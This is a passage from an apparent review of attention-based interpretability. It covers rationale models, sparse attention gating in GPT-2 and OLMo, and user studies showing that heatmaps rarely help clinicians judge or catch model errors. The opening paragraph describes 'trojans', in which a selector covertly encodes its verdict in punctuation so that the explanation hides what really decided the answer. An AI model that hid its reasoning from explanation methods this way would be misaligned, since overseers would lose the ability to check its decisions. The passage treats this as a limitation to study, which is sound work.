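A different approach is to use a rationale model, in which one part selects some words from a text and a second part predicts the answer from those words alone. The unselected words therefore get no weight, rather than a small one. According to Bastings and Filippova, such models can guarantee faithful explanations, but they may be open to what Jacovi and Goldberg call trojans. The first part reads the whole text, so it can pass on its own verdict through its choice of words. If it always selected a full stop from positive reviews and a comma from negative ones, the second part could classify them perfectly. The explanation would correctly show that the second part used only punctuation, but it would omit the words that decided the verdict.

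*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* applies hard selection inside existing language models. Each head gets a gate for every pair of positions, and its output becomes

(G ⊙ softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ)) V

where G contains only zeros and ones and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. Further training closes as many gates as possible while keeping the model's prediction error below a set limit. Because the remaining weights no longer have to sum to 1, a head can take nothing at all and doesn't need a sink.

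GPT-2 small kept 0.22% of its connections and the 7-billion-parameter model OLMo kept 0.44%, with slightly higher prediction error in both. On the repeated letters, 9 heads accounted for 90% of GPT-2's preference for the right answer, down from 61. In a toy model that adds two-digit numbers, the maps look like a worked sum. The first layer attends to the two digits to be added, and the next attends to the carried digit only if there is one.

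Some claims about these models are true by construction, and others still need a test.

| Claim | True by construction? |
|---|---|
| The second part of a rationale model read no unselected words | Yes, if it receives the words themselves and not hidden states that mix them |
| The selected words are the evidence for the answer | No, because the selection itself can carry the verdict |
| A head moved nothing directly through a closed gate | Yes |
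| Nothing from that position reached the other one | No, because it may have gone through other heads or positions |
| An open gate affected the answer | No, because later layers may ignore what came through |
| The original model worked the same way | No, because the extra training can change how the model does the task |

The addition maps therefore show which digits each layer could use, but not whether it added them. The researchers warn against treating sparse circuits as complete explanations.

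According to the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), the main drawback of sparse attention is that it requires fine-tuning a trained model. The review also covers training with most of a model's weights at zero, which produces much smaller circuits but is unstable and hard to scale. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) uses this method, partly because earlier circuits built from features did not fully explain attention patterns.

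### Do the maps help people?

In *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, Akula and Zhu (2022) tested whether heatmaps help people judge a model. They recruited 180 people with no background in computer vision and showed them how an image classifier labelled photographs of birds. One group saw only the predictions, and each of the eight other groups also saw one kind of explanation. The participants then predicted which images the classifier would label correctly.

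The five groups with heatmaps did not do significantly better than the group with no explanations. People did significantly better with explanations that named a concept, such as stripes, or that showed what change to the image would have changed the answer. Participants rated the heatmaps 1.5 to 2.1 out of 9 for usefulness, and the three other kinds of explanation 6.1 to 7.4.

Despite the title, none of the five heatmaps showed attention weights. They came from gradients and similar saliency methods applied to an image network without an attention mechanism. The study is good evidence that heatmaps don't help lay people on this task, but only indirect evidence about attention.

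Evidence from professionals has the same gap. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. Only two of the studies used attention maps. Explanations increased trust in 24 of the 33 studies that measured it explicitly, but the evidence that they improve decisions is weaker. In one of the more rigorous studies, 35 neurosurgeons were 82.5% accurate on their own, 87.7% with a model's predictions and 88.5% when they also saw heatmaps. The gain from adding heatmaps was not significant.

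Clinicians don't trust every map. *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy* (2025) reports that seven radiologists found its heatmaps too broad and often off target. Five fully distrusted the model and two leaned towards distrust. In *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, by contrast, clinicians gave scores for each input higher ratings for trust and understanding than rules or counterfactuals. These ratings measure how convincing an explanation is, not whether it is faithful to the model.

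The same is true when experts choose between attention maps. In a blind test in *How Do Medical MLLMs Fail?* (2026), five clinicians saw two attention maps for each image and chose the one that looked "more clinically reasonable and trustworthy".

### Sensible maps for wrong answers

Developers often present attention maps as a safeguard. *An advanced hybrid deep learning framework for high-precision brain tumor detection* claims that doctors can use them to check that a model focuses on the right part of a scan, and so trust its decisions. This only works if the maps look worse when the model is wrong. Suppose a model is wrong in 20 of 100 cases, and its map looks sensible in 90% of the cases it gets right and 90% of those it gets wrong. A doctor who accepts only predictions with sensible maps will accept 90, of which 18 are wrong, so the error rate is still 20%, though the doctor may now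 feel more confident.

Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, found something similar in real data. They trained two image models, one of them a transformer, and examined 303,768 decisions by each at hospitals in the United States and Vietnam. They measured how strongly the models' saliency maps, not their attention weights, concentrated on the chest. At the hospital that supplied the training data, this measure ranked a correct finding above a false alarm 48% of the time for one model and 52% for the other, where guessing would give 50%. Ranking by the models' own confidence was right 65% and 66% of the time.

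In Vietnam, the measure did distinguish correct findings from false alarms for the non-transformer model, but adding it to a confidence-based error detector made the detector worse. After adjusting for confidence, more concentrated maps went with slightly more errors at the first hospital but with fewer in Vietnam. A doctor who had learned at one hospital which maps to trust could therefore be misled at another.

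An attention map can also lead people to reject a model's correct answer. In *A Concept-informed Interpretable Artificial Intelligence Framework for Breast Ultrasound Diagnosis* (2026), eight radiologists saw heatmaps of a model's attention. In one case, the model correctly identified a cancer, but seven radiologists thought it was focusing on the wrong region, and seven kept their diagnosis of a benign lesion. In another, the model wrongly reported a cancer. Six radiologists thought it was focusing on the wrong region, and six rightly kept their diagnosis. The researchers chose these cases because they were controversial, so the results don't show how often this happens.

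Few studies have measured whether explanations help clinicians catch a model's mistakes. Of the 51 studies that Ud Din and colleagues reviewed, six tested this explicitly. Two found a benefit, both with explanations designed to discourage uncritical acceptance, and two found harm. In one of the studies that found harm, which did not use attention maps, clinicians accepted the model's answer in 86% of the cases where researchers had deliberately made it wrong. In *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* (2024), clinicians who saw saliency maps were right 25% of the time when the model was wrong, the same as those who had no AI. Another review, *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, links excessive reliance to time pressure and to explanations that feel very reassuring.

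Attention may be more useful for detecting errors when nobody has to judge whether a map looks sensible. Kang and colleagues tracked how their fitted scores moved between image regions as a model reasoned. The scores tended to move around more when the model went on to fail. After 30% of the reasoning, a measure of this movement ranked a failure above a success 69% of the time. This is a modest warning signal, and it doesn't explain what went wrong.
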